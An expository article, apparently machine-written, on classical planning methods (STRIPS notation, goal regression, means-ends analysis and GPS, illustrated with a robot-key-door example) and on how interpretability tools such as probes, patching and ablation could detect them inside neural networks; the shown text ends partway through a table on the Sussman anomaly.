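# Testing trained neural networks for backward, means-ends and bidirectional planning

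## What a planner is and what it would mean to find one inside a network

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one before taking the first action. Classical AI offers three well-understood methods that use the goal to guide this process. Goal regression works backward from the goal. Means-ends analysis finds differences between the present situation and the goal and picks actions that remove them. Bidirectional search works from both ends until the two searches meet. Neural networks that nobody programmed to plan now play chess, solve puzzles and write out solutions with many steps. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, use the three methods as templates for what these networks might be doing.

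### States, actions and goals

Classical planning assumes a finite world that changes only when its single actor acts, actions with one predictable result each, and full knowledge of the current situation (Nau, 2025, *Deterministic Representation and Acting*). Most real environments violate these assumptions, and Nau accepts the resulting errors as long as they are rare and do little damage. The assumptions mostly help researchers study networks, because they can compute the correct plan exactly and compare it with what the network does.

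A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The obvious way to describe a world is to list every state and the result of each action in it. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a textbook section, does this for a robot that delivers coffee and mail between four locations. Even this small world has 64 states, and adding a battery level for the robot would mean rewriting every entry.

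The usual alternative is the STRIPS notation, which takes its name from a planning program for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described an action by its preconditions, a list of statements to add and a list of statements to delete; the conference version is Fikes and Nilsson (1971), also titled *STRIPS*. Textbooks now use a simplified form. In the version that Speck (2022), in *The STRIPS Planning Formalism*, teaches, a state s is the set of facts that are true, and any fact outside the set is false. An action a has three sets of facts: pre(a), the preconditions; add(a), the facts it makes true; and del(a), the facts it makes false. The action is applicable in s when pre(a) ⊆ s, and it produces the new state

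s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

To get the new state, one takes the old state, removes the facts the action deletes and adds the facts it adds. Everything the action does not mention stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes used this convention to get around what AI researchers call the frame problem. An earlier system by Green needed axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, for instance that objects stay in place when the robot moves. After every move, it might have to prove that a box was still where it had been.

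A goal G is also a set of facts, but a partial description: it names what must hold at the end and leaves everything else open. A state s satisfies the goal when G ⊆ s. (Some goals must hold at every moment, such as staying away from a dangerous place. The goals here need to hold only at the end.)

### A robot, a key and a door

The example throughout is a robot that starts in room A and must reach room C. The door between A and C is locked, and the key is in room B, which the robot can enter freely from A. Six facts describe the situation: in-A, in-B, in-C, key-in-B, have-key and open. The problem has five relevant actions.

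| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| go A to B | in-A | in-B | in-A |
| go B to A | in-B | in-A | in-B |
| take key | in-B, key-in-B | have-key | key-in-B |
| unlock | in-A, have-key | open | nothing |
| enter | in-A, open | in-C | in-A |

The start state is {in-A, key-in-B} and the goal is {in-C}. The shortest plan has five steps:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
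| 1 | go A to B | in-B, key-in-B |
| 2 | take key | in-B, have-key |
| 3 | go B to A | in-A, have-key |
| 4 | unlock | in-A, have-key, open |
| 5 | enter | in-C, have-key, open |

The last state contains in-C, so the plan works. It also contains have-key and open, which the goal never asked for.

The world also has ten lamps, which the robot can switch from anywhere and which do not affect the door. Each lamp has one fact for on and one for off, with one action to switch it on and one to switch it off, so exactly ten lamp actions are applicable in any state. The lamps make the world big without making the problem hard. They increase the number of states the robot can reach from 7 to 7 × 2¹⁰ = 7,168. A full table of states, actions and results would have 81,920 rows, while STRIPS notation needs 25 action descriptions. The goal {in-C} is true in 1,024 of the reachable states, one for each setting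 of the lamps.

A plan is a path through a graph in which each point is a state and each arrow is an action leading from one state to the next. The simplest planner, the forward search in *State-Space Planning*, begins at the start state and checks whether the current state satisfies the goal. If it does not, the planner picks an applicable action, applies it, appends it to the plan and repeats. This procedure can move the robot back and forth between A and B forever. The standard fix is to abandon a path as soon as its newest state equals, or is a subset of, an earlier state on the same path. Dropping subsets is safe because preconditions only require facts to be present, so extra facts cannot block a plan. More generally, any sequence of actions that leads from a state s to a goal state also leads to one from every superset of s (*Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique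 Optimal Plan*, 2026). If the door had been open at the start, the five-step plan would still succeed, though it would no longer be the shortest.

### Layers, ticks and three tools

Training fixes a network's weights. Each input then produces its own activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and any planning the network does has to take place in these numbers.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or the squares of a board) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original input and everything the layers have written so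 far. Within a layer, attention heads read information from one token's stream and write it into another's. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so any intermediate results of planning should be there at some depth. The number of layers limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, the network can take before it produces an output.

A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, carrying a block of activations called the hidden state from one application to the next. Some recurrent networks that play games compute several times per move, and each round of computation is called a tick. The board doesn't change between ticks within a move, so any change in the hidden state comes from further computation on the same position. Ticks are therefore roughly like layers in a transformer.

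One of the three main tools for examining activations is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some chosen quantity from them. To build one for the robot, a researcher would record the network's activations in thousands of situations, label each situation (say, "the robot will take the key later on"), train the classifier on most of the data and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) notes. A probe can also score well by detecting something other than the intended quantity. If the goal is always room C, the robot will take the key later on exactly when the key is still in B, so a probe that detects only the key's current location would predict this future action perfectly. The test is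 informative only when the data include situations in which the key's location doesn't determine whether the robot will take it, for example because the goal doesn't require the key.

Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run of a network with those from a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. For example, the right first move from the start state is to go to B, but on a second input that differs only in that the door is already open, the right first move is to enter. A researcher can run the network on the start state, swap in the activations from the open-door run at one layer and one token, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the output shifts to "enter", the swapped activations carry something the choice depends on. It could be a step in a plan, or it could just be the fact that the door is open, which a later part of the network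 uses.

The choice of the second input therefore matters, because if the two inputs differ in many ways, almost all the activations differ and the patch is uninformative. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a study of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, uses pairs of positions whose difference should affect a computation that looks ahead but hardly affect a shallow rule of thumb. The locked and the open door are such a pair, since a rule like "move towards room C" gives the same move for both. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies patching to language models that write rhyming couplets, one layer at a time at two chosen token positions. A full sweep takes one pass through the network for every component, so researchers often use a faster approximation first to draw up a shortlist.

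A patch at one place can miss an effect that the network spreads over several components, so a null result does not show that the component is uninvolved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in crediting patching with "definitive causal claims". Patching and probing also work well together. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of a network that solves box-pushing puzzles, the researchers edit the activations so that a probe's reading changes, then count how often the network's action changes to match.

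Ablation is cruder than either. The researcher removes or resets part of the network, such as by setting some activations to zero or to their average, or by wiping a recurrent network's hidden state between moves, and checks what gets worse. If performance collapses, it depended on the missing part, but the result doesn't show what that part held. The drop may also exaggerate the part's importance, because zeroed activations can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. If nothing gets worse, another component may have supplied the same information.

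### Planning and remembered moves

None of this would be needed if good play were proof of planning. For the robot, five rules are enough, as long as it always applies the first one that fits:

1. In A with the door open: enter.
2. In A with the key: unlock.
3. In A otherwise: go to B.
4. In B with the key still lying there: take it.
5. In B otherwise: go to A.

From every state the robot can get into, these rules produce the shortest route to room C. A network that had stored them would play perfectly without representing any future moment. Nilsson and Fikes acknowledged in 1970 that many problems need no search and can be solved by a specialised program. In a trained network, the looking ahead may also have taken place during training, through long trial and error, with only its results left in the weights.

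The rules can fail when the goal changes. Suppose the robot must end up in room B with the door unlocked, so that the goal is {in-B, open}. The first four steps of the old plan are still right, but the fifth should be to go back to B. The rules instead send the robot into room C, which it cannot leave. A planner with the same five action descriptions needs only the new goal. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between a domain (the facts and the actions) and the problems within it, which differ in start or goal and whose number grows exponentially with the number of facts. A network that does well on many new combinations of start and goal is therefore unlikely to be looking up its answers in a literal table. It may still be using rules of thumb that happen to carry over, which is a reason to test on problems where short-sighted play fails.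 The Sokoban study does so by evaluating its probes on levels that a greedy player cannot solve.

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) sets out the working standard for evidence from inside the network, as applied to networks that solve route-finding problems. Researchers first use a probe to show that the activations represent a future decision, then intervene to show that the network relies on that representation. This is a sensible standard, but a network could meet it by recalling a stored sequence. For example, a chess network that has stored a ten-move opening might recognise the position, load the whole line into its activations, and let the later moves influence the first. It would then be representing and using future moves without having worked anything out. To call it a planner in the classical sense, one would also want evidence of which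 states or subgoals it went through to arrive at the later moves, and in what order.

### Why the direction matters

That order depends on the direction of the search, which behaviour alone does not reveal, because the five-step plan is the same whichever end a planner starts from. Knowing the direction would tell researchers what they can hope to read from the activations. Elhage and colleagues hope that reverse-engineering networks will help explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of more powerful models. A system that works backward from its goal, or by removing differences, has to form subgoals such as have-key before it moves, so somebody monitoring its activations could in principle see what it was about to try to obtain. A forward search would reveal less, because it contains many imagined states, some of which include have-key, with nothing to mark have-key as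 a subgoal.

The direction of search also determines which experiments make sense, because forward and backward search work differently. According to Nebel and Mattmüller (2013), in *Planning as search*, a forward search begins from a single state and gets exactly one successor for each action, whereas a backward search begins from a set of goal states and may find several possible predecessors for each action. In a backward search, the space of subgoals is the same wherever the robot starts. According to *Regression Planning*, the start state is used only to determine when to stop and to suggest which subgoals look promising. Moving the robot should therefore leave the available subgoals unchanged, while giving it a new goal should replace them.

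Forward and backward search also fail in different places. Eleven actions are applicable in the start state, and ten of them operate lamps. An unguided forward search has to consider all eleven, then ten more at every state it reaches. Only one of the 25 actions, enter, adds in-C, so a backward search from in-C does not need to consider the lamp actions.

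## Goal regression: planning backward from the goal

Goal regression starts from the goal and works out, one action at a time, what must have been true before. The robot's last action must be enter, because no other action puts it in room C. Just before that, the robot must be in A and the door must be open. These two facts form a new subgoal, and the search repeats the process from there. It stops when it reaches a subgoal that the start state satisfies.

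### The regression rule

The search considers an action a for a subgoal G only if a is relevant. Under the definition in *State-Space Planning*, a relevant action adds at least one fact in G and deletes none of them:

add(a) ∩ G ≠ ∅ and del(a) ∩ G = ∅

Regressing G through a then gives the new subgoal

G′ = (G ∖ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

Regressing a goal *G* through an action *a* removes the facts that *a* makes true and adds *a*'s preconditions. Every other fact in *G* stays, because *a* does not make it true, so it must already be true before *a*.

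The rule is exact, meaning that a state satisfies G′ if and only if the robot can do a there and G holds afterwards. Doing a in state s produces (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a). For this to contain G, s must already contain every fact in G that a doesn't add, and a must not delete any of those facts. No action in the robot's world both adds and deletes the same fact, so this means G ∖ add(a) ⊆ s and del(a) ∩ G = ∅. The action must also be applicable, so pre(a) ⊆ s. Together, the two conditions on s amount to G′ ⊆ s. Nebel and Mattmüller (2013), in *Principles of AI Planning*, prove the same result for a much wider class of actions. Rintanen, in *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning*, calls the result of regression the weakest precondition, meaning the least that a state must satisfy to guarantee the condition one step later.

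Without the delete check, the rule can give wrong plans. Suppose the key breaks off in the lock, so that unlock deletes have-key, and the goal is {open, have-key}. Unlock adds open, so without the check, regressing the goal through it gives {in-A, have-key}. The robot can achieve these conditions, but the resulting plan ends with the door open and no key. The check rules out unlock as the last action.

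The check can also determine the order of actions in a plan. In an example from *Regression Planning*, a robot has to satisfy Sam's wish for coffee and be holding coffee at the end. Delivering coffee leaves the robot without any, so it has to pick some up last.

The other half of the definition, that a must add something in G, only saves work. Regressing {in-C} through switching on lamp 1 would be correct, and would give {in-C, lamp-1-off}. But every state that satisfies this subgoal also satisfies {in-C}, so the step would only make the problem harder. More generally, a backward search can drop any subgoal that is a superset of an earlier one on the same path, because each extra fact is another condition to satisfy. Forward search instead drops states that are subsets of earlier ones.

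A subgoal looks like a state but stands for many of them. The robot can reach 1,024 states that satisfy {in-A, open}, one for each setting of the lamps. It can reach 2,048 that satisfy {in-A, have-key}, because the door may be locked or open. Applying the rule once to a subgoal covers all the states that satisfy it.

### The robot's problem, worked backward

| Steps before the end | Subgoal | Regress through | Drops out | Comes in |
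|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {in-C} | enter | in-C | in-A, open |
| 1 | {in-A, open} | unlock | open | have-key |
| 2 | {in-A, have-key} | go B to A | in-A | in-B |
| 3 | {in-B, have-key} | take key | have-key | key-in-B |
| 4 | {in-B, key-in-B} | go A to B | in-B | in-A |
| 5 | {in-A, key-in-B} | none | | |

The start state satisfies the last subgoal, so the search stops. Reading the actions from the bottom up gives the five-step plan. In the lecture slides *CS 730/830*, Ruml quotes Aristotle making the same observation about deliberation, that the last step in the analysis is the first to be carried out.

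The table shows only the successful path. The subgoal {in-A, open} has a second relevant action, go B to A. Regressing through it gives {in-B, open}, since the robot could have opened the door earlier and then gone to B. Regressing that subgoal through go A to B leads back to {in-A, open}, which the search has already visited. No subgoal in this problem has more than two relevant actions out of the 25.

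### Subgoals that can never hold

The subgoal {in-A, have-key} also has a second relevant action. Take key adds have-key and deletes only key-in-B, which the subgoal doesn't mention. Regressing through it gives

{in-A, in-B, key-in-B}

which requires the robot to be in two rooms at once. The rule is still exact here. If the robot could be in both rooms, taking the key would leave it in A with the key. But no such state can arise, and no single action description contains that information. It follows only from the start state and all the actions together.

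Planners handle this with mutexes, sets of facts that can never all be true in the same state. That in-A and in-B are mutex can be proved by regression itself. We can regress {in-A, in-B} through every action, relevant or not. The delete check rules out both moves between A and B, and also enter. Every other action leaves in-A and in-B in the subgoal, so the robot would already have been in both rooms before that action. Since the robot does not start in both rooms, no sequence of actions can put it in both. Rintanen uses regression in a general algorithm for finding facts of this kind, which planners call invariants.

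A search that has this mutex discards {in-A, in-B, key-in-B} immediately. It also discards {in-A, in-B, have-key}, which comes from regressing {in-B, open} through unlock. This leaves seven subgoals instead of nine. Without the mutex, the two extra subgoals would soon reach dead ends, because both moves delete a fact that each subgoal needs. In larger problems, a search can spend most of its time on impossible subgoals.

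Mutexes between pairs of facts miss some impossible subgoals. For example, a robot with two hands can hold any two of three boxes, so no two of the "holding" facts are mutex, but it cannot hold all three. Working out exactly which subgoals are achievable is as hard as planning itself, so practical planners detect only some of the impossible ones.

### What the lamps cost

A forward search that tries shorter plans first generates at least 630 of the 7,168 states that the lamps make reachable before it finds the five-step plan. None of the seven subgoals in the backward search includes a lamp, because no lamp action adds anything the robot needs and no useful action has a lamp among its preconditions, so the backward search would be the same however many lamps there were.

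This advantage depends on the goal. If the robot also had to finish with all ten lamps on, every subgoal would have to specify a setting for every lamp, and there would be 7 × 2¹⁰ = 7,168 possible subgoals, the same as the number of reachable states. In some worlds, backward search has a larger space to search than forward search. For n facts, Ruml gives 2ⁿ states and 3ⁿ subgoals, because a state makes each fact true or false, while a subgoal may also leave it unspecified. For the settings of ten lamps, that is 1,024 states and 59,049 subgoals.

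Backward search can also have too many relevant actions. If any of fifty keys opened the door, regressing {in-A, open} would give fifty subgoals. The remedy in *State-Space Planning* is lifting, which leaves the choice of key open, so the subgoal becomes "in A with some key that fits". The search then has far fewer branches, but it is more complicated because the planner has to keep track of what it later substitutes for "some key".

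### Origins in the 1970s

*WARPLAN*, an Edinburgh memo (Warren, 1974), gives the regression rule in almost its modern form. The "retrace" step in the planner it describes takes the facts a plan must protect, removes those that the plan's last action adds, and inserts that action's preconditions.

Warren needed the rule because plans for two goals can interfere. WARPLAN was not a pure backward search, since it sometimes had to insert an action in the middle of a plan it had already built. Suppose the last step moves block a from the floor onto block b. If the planner inserts an action before that step, "a is on b" isn't true yet, so the planner has to protect what the step needs, namely that a is on the floor and both blocks are clear. Warren also let users declare combinations of facts impossible, for instance that a block is clear while another sits on it. He noted that this was optional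 but could bring "a huge improvement in performance" in some domains. These declarations served the same purpose as today's mutexes, but users wrote them by hand.

Waldinger (1981), a reprint of the 1977 work *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, used a similar strategy of making a plan for one goal, then modifying it until it also achieves the second. A chart of planning systems by Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) groups WARPLAN with Waldinger's work under "action or goal regression". So the rule began as a tool for repairing plans, and searching backward from the goal is only one of its uses.

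### Why most planners search forward

The planners that took the lead around 2000 relied on heuristics, quick estimates of how far away the goal is. Refanidis and Vlahavas (2011) list several from that period, some searching forward through states and others backward through subgoals. To estimate the distance between two states, most of them first estimated how far each fact was from one of the states.

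Backward search seemed to have an advantage because the start state never changes. The planner can estimate once how hard each fact is to achieve from there and reuse these estimates for every subgoal, while a forward search has to recompute its estimates in each new state. Hasselrot (2003), in course notes on the backward planner HSPr, gives this as the reason for HSPr's speed.

In the robot's problem, a heuristic can favor an impossible subgoal. Suppose the estimate for a fact is one step for the action that achieves it, plus the estimated steps for that action's preconditions. From the start, in-A and key-in-B take 0 steps, in-B takes 1, have-key takes 2 and open takes 3. If the estimate for a subgoal is the sum over its facts, {in-B, have-key}, which is on the correct path, gets 3, while the impossible {in-A, in-B, key-in-B} gets 1. A search that always extends the subgoal with the lowest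 estimate would therefore extend the impossible one first. Because the estimate treats the facts separately, it ignores that the robot loses in-A by getting in-B. According to Sikorski (2003), in *Planning as Heuristic Search*, HSPr used mutexes to avoid useless parts of the search space. But a heuristic that treats facts separately remains weak even when the subgoal is possible. Ruml lists weaker heuristics as a disadvantage of backward search, because a subgoal describes a state only partly.

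Repeated work is also harder to detect. A forward search can store the states it has visited and check whether a new one is among them. Subgoals can overlap without being equal. For example, {in-A, open} and {in-A, have-key} share 1,024 reachable states, but a test for equality would not detect the overlap. The problem gets worse when actions have conditional effects. Suppose a button opens the door only when lamp 1 is on. If the door is open after the robot presses the button, either it was already open or lamp 1 was on. The subgoal now contains an "or", and over a long plan such formulas can grow exponentially. Nebel and Mattmüller point out that for subgoals in this general form, even detecting duplicates is NP-hard or coNP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

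FF and Fast Downward Stone Soup, which were named among the best planners of their time in 2013, both search forward through single states. In *Revisiting Regression in Planning*, Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues (2013) observed that researchers had largely abandoned backward search over the previous decade, while the theory and performance of forward search improved. They tried to revive backward search by applying those improvements to it. Alcázar Saiz returned to regression in his doctoral thesis, *Generation and Exploitation of Intermediate Goals in Automated Planning* (2014).

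Little of this bears on whether a neural network would plan backward. Planning researchers gave up regression largely because of memory, bookkeeping and the quality of heuristics on ordinary computers. A trained network has different limits, such as its number of layers and how much it can represent at each one.

### Regression and the size of a network

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) calculates some of these requirements for networks that take a state and a goal and output the next action, without any search outside the network. Relational neural networks, which include graph neural networks and transformers, accept any number of objects and reuse the same weights for all of them. Their depth is the number of layers. Their breadth is the largest number of objects for which they keep a joint representation, so a network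 of breadth 2 has a vector for each pair of objects.

Plain backward search can be implemented directly as such a network. Layer 0 holds the goal, and each later layer holds every subgoal one step further back. For the robot, layer 1 would hold {in-A, open} and layer 5 would hold {in-A, key-in-B}. The network would match that last subgoal to the current state and output "go A to B". The network's depth grows with the length of the plan, and its breadth grows with the number of facts in the largest subgoal. In Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, that number grows without limit as blocks are added.

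To reduce the breadth, Mao and colleagues use serialised goal regression, which takes an action's preconditions one at a time in a fixed order. The robot needs rules such as these:

- For in-C: get open, then in-A, then enter.
- For open: get have-key, then in-A, then unlock.
- For have-key: check key-in-B, then get in-B, then take the key.

The order matters. A robot that secured in-A first and insisted on keeping it could never fetch the key.

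While working on a later precondition, the search may have to protect earlier ones. The width of a rule is the number of protected facts it inherits from the goal it serves, plus the largest number of its own earlier preconditions that need protecting at any point. A problem has width k if rules of width k are enough to solve it. In the robot's problem, nothing needs protecting because walking back to A cannot lose the key, so the width is 0. Even if the robot protected every precondition it had achieved, it would protect at most one at a time.

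Blocks World has width 1. For example, to clear block B when A is on top of it, the robot clears A, empties its hand and lifts A off. While emptying its hand, it has to keep A clear, or it might put the held block back on A.

The main theorems need a somewhat stronger condition, roughly that the best plan for the next fact also achieves the earlier facts that the rule leaves unprotected. When this condition holds, serialised regression takes time on the order of Nᵏ⁺¹, where N is the number of facts. A network of breadth (k + 1)β can then solve the problem, where β is the largest number of objects in a single fact. Blocks World has facts like "a is on b", so β is 2 and a breadth of 4 is enough for any number of blocks. The required depth still grows with the length of the plan.

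The network can be much shallower if a simple test on the current state shows which rule to use. It then only has to follow one chain of unmet preconditions. From the start state, in-C needs open, open needs have-key, have-key needs in-B, and in-B needs in-A, which is already true, so the robot goes to B. In favourable cases the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the plan length. But someone has to design the test or train a network to compute it, and for some problems no simple test may exist.

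Mao and colleagues analysed six standard problems with single-fact goals, which fall into three classes:

| Breadth needed | Depth needed | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | Gripper (carrying objects between directly connected rooms) |
| constant | grows with the number of objects | Blocks World, Logistics, Rover, Elevator |
| grows | grows | Sokoban |

In Sokoban, several boxes may block the way to a square, and no simple rule gives the order in which to move them. The paper concludes that a network of fixed size likely cannot solve Sokoban in general. Such a network might still do well on levels up to a certain size.

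They also trained small networks by reinforcement learning on problems with about 10 objects and tested them on up to 50. In Assembly3, the network has to pick three matching objects in order, so the first choice depends on matches two steps away.

| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, success | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3, success | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
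| Logistics, success | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks World, plan length | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks World, plan length | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Here n is the number of objects, so the networks in the fourth and sixth rows get deeper as the problem grows. In Blocks World both networks always succeeded, but the shallow one needed far longer plans. Both could succeed because dropping blocks on the table at random eventually works.

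The results match the predicted depths, but they are weak evidence that the networks regress goals. The experiments measured success and plan length but did not examine the activations. In the Logistics task, the network has to find a route through a graph, and each layer can pass information only a limited distance along it. Longer routes would therefore need more layers whether the network searched forward from the truck or backward from the destination.

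The theorems are also upper bounds, showing that a network of a certain size can solve the problem, but not that training would find that network or that a smaller one would fail. Mao and colleagues give an example of a shortcut. If the input includes which blocks are above which others, directly or indirectly, the network can find the top block of a stack with a single rule instead of working its way up. Having several goals at once makes planning harder, because usually no order of achieving them one by one gives the shortest plan. Mao and colleagues can get around this by merging facts into combined ones, but the number of facts then grows exponentially with the number of goals.

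Low regression width does not favour backward computation either. Mao and colleagues prove that any problem of regression width k, under the stronger condition, can also be solved by a forward search called Iterated Width, which keeps track of combinations of up to k + 1 facts. They use this search to prove that a network of breadth (k + 1)β is enough, because forward search is easier to build. Each layer of that network records which combinations of facts the robot can reach from its current state, and no layer contains subgoals.

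## Means-ends analysis: working on the difference between here and the goal

In means-ends analysis, the planner compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that removes it. If that action isn't possible yet, the planner works on whatever is preventing it. The planner compares the present state with the goal again after every action, whereas goal regression uses the present state only to decide when to stop.

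Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, illustrate means-ends analysis with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car would remove it, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries but doesn't know that the parent needs one, so the parent has to find a telephone.

### The General Problem Solver

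The General Problem Solver, or GPS, dates from 1957, according to *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963). Newell and Simon wrote about it the following year in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). It grew out of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. GPS was also a work of psychology, because its designers wanted it to reproduce how college students solved logic problems while thinking aloud.

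GPS works with objects and with operators that turn one object into another. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are twelve rules for rewriting them. GPS has three types of goal:

- **Transform** object *a* into object *b*. GPS compares the two. If they differ, it sets up a goal to reduce the most important difference, and then a new goal to transform the result into *b*.
- **Reduce** a difference between *a* and *b*. GPS looks for an operator that affects this kind of difference and sets up a goal to apply it.
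- **Apply** an operator to *a*. GPS compares *a* with the form of input the operator needs. If *a* doesn't have that form, GPS sets up a goal to transform *a* into something that does.

A transform goal can therefore lead to a reduce goal, then an apply goal, then another transform goal, and so on until GPS reaches an operator it can use immediately.

To find an operator, GPS uses a table of connections, which lists the operators that affect each kind of difference. Newell and colleagues wrote the table for logic by hand, but pointed out that a program could build it by comparing the two sides of each rule. In STRIPS notation, the add lists provide this information. The difference between a state s and a goal G is G ∖ s, the set of goal facts not yet true, and the operators connected to a missing fact are the actions that add it.

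GPS also needs a ranking of differences by difficulty. It works on the hardest difference first, and may introduce new ones while removing it, as long as they are easier. The ranking for logic has eight levels. The hardest difference is a missing variable, and the easiest is having the right parts in the wrong positions.

In one example, GPS had to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R was at the wrong end, so GPS first swapped the two sides. The left side then had "implies" where it needed "or". The first rule in the table for this kind of difference didn't fit the formula, and making it fit would have meant removing another difference of the same kind. GPS rejected that subgoal because it was no easier than the goal it was meant to serve. The next rule rewrote "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q", and swapping P and Q gave the target formula. The solution has three steps, and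 GPS set up 16 goals to find it.

The ranking stops GPS from looping, but a bad ranking can stop it from finding a solution. For the robot, a good ranking puts in-C first, then open, then have-key, then being in A or B. If being in B ranked above have-key, GPS would reject "get to B" as a step towards getting the key, so the robot would never fetch it.

The same core program proved trigonometric identities, and a later version came with the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle as well as logic. The "general" in GPS's name refers to how it searches. For each subject, somebody had to supply the operators, the differences and their ranking, which contain much of the knowledge that makes the search work.

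### The robot's problem, worked by differences

At the start, the goal fact in-C is missing, and only enter adds it. Enter needs in-A, which is true, and open, which isn't. Unlock adds open, but it needs have-key. Take key adds have-key, but it needs in-B. Go A to B adds in-B, and the robot can do it now. The planner has set up four nested goals, in-C, open, have-key and in-B, before choosing a first move.

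| Present state | Missing facts, in the order found | Action |
|---|---|---|
| in-A, key-in-B | in-C, open, have-key, in-B | go A to B |
| in-B, key-in-B | none for take key | take key |
| in-B, have-key | in-A, for unlock | go B to A |
| in-A, have-key | none for unlock | unlock |
| in-A, have-key, open | none for enter | enter |

Means-ends analysis differs most from goal regression in the third row. When the planner first considered unlock, the robot was in A, so in-A wasn't a difference. It became one when the robot left A to fetch the key. The planner detects this only when it has the key and compares the state with unlock's preconditions again. Without the second comparison, it would try to unlock the door from the wrong room.

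People sometimes plan this way too. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) describes a nine-year-old, Cathy, who had to get three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds across a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. She sent the two lighter men over, turned to the heaviest, and only then realised that somebody had to bring the boat back. In VanLehn's means-ends model, the need to return the boat comes up at the same point. The evidence is about two minutes of talk from one child, and the model uses rules of thumb specific to this puzzle, so the match mainly shows that means-ends analysis can describe such behaviour.

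### Which way the search runs

Means-ends analysis chooses actions by looking back from the goal, but applies them forward from the present state. VanLehn calls the backward part operator subgoaling, which means picking an action without checking that it is possible, then making its unmet preconditions a subgoal. If no chosen action ever had an unmet precondition, the method would be ordinary forward search with a preference for actions that reduce the difference between the present state and the goal. VanLehn distinguishes this from backward chaining, which starts at the goal state and applies actions in reverse.

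Means-ends analysis also produces different subgoals from goal regression, which keeps every required fact in its subgoals. One step before unlock, regression has the subgoal {in-A, have-key}, and it adds the return to A to its plan before it adds taking the key. Means-ends analysis has only have-key, because in-A is already true, so its subgoals depend on the current state. If the robot started with the key in hand, means-ends analysis would never make have-key a subgoal, while regression would still produce {in-A, have-key} and then find that the start state satisfies it.

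Both methods ignore the ten lamps because no lamp action removes a difference that matters. Finding that a network considers only useful actions is therefore not enough to tell which of the two it uses.

GPS was slightly more flexible than this description suggests. According to Newell, the 1963 version kept one list of formulas it had derived by working forward and another for working backward. It used only the forward list on the logic problem above.

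### The STRIPS program and its goal stack

The 1971 STRIPS program used means-ends analysis, though it is often described as a regression planner. In a 1981 survey of problem-solving programs, Sacerdoti calls means-ends analysis the central search algorithm of both GPS and STRIPS. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that Fikes had arrived from Carnegie Mellon in 1969 "steeped in a GPS-based heuristic problem solving tradition". Their design combined means-ends search with a theorem prover, which checked whether a goal followed from the description of a single state. When the proof failed, STRIPS used the unfinished part of the proof as the difference to remove.

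The confusion is understandable because the STRIPS program shares its name with the notation, whose three lists are exactly what the regression rule needs. Many accounts also describe any method that chooses actions from the goal as "working backward". Sacerdoti does this too when he introduces means-ends analysis, but he treats goal regression as a separate technique and credits it to Waldinger and Warren, whose work came after STRIPS.

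A program like this can keep its unfinished goals on a stack, a list in which the newest item must be handled first. Before the robot's first move, the stack holds in-C at the bottom, then open, have-key and in-B, each with the action chosen to achieve it. When the robot reaches B, the planner removes in-B and returns to have-key. GPS kept its goals in a tree, but it also worked on one goal at a time, moving up to the parent goal or down to a new subgoal.

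A stack works well when each goal has one natural next step, but when the goal contains several facts, the planner has to finish one before starting another. According to Sacerdoti, planners usually have no good reason to prefer one order, so they often choose a wrong one and search for a long time.

Suppose the door is already open and the robot must end up in C with the key. If the planner deals with in-C first, the robot walks into C, which it cannot leave, and the key stays in B. GPS works on the hardest difference first, which gives this order. The reverse order works because the robot gets the key before entering C.

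### The Sussman anomaly

In other problems no order works well. The standard example, named after Gerald Sussman, has three blocks. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and it can go onto the table or onto a block with nothing on top. At the start, the blue block is on the red one, and the green block is on the table. The goal has two parts: red on green, and green on blue.

If the planner starts with the subgoal of putting red on green, it moves blue off red and onto the table, then puts red on green. It then has to take red off again to put green on blue, and afterwards put red back on green.

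If the planner starts by putting the green block on the blue one, it can do that immediately. But then the red block has two blocks above it, and the planner has to take the whole tower apart.

| Move | Red on green first | Green on blue first | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue to table | green onto blue | blue to table |
| 2 | red onto green | green to table | green onto blue |
| 3 | red to table | blue to table | red onto green |
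| 4 | green onto blue | red onto green | |
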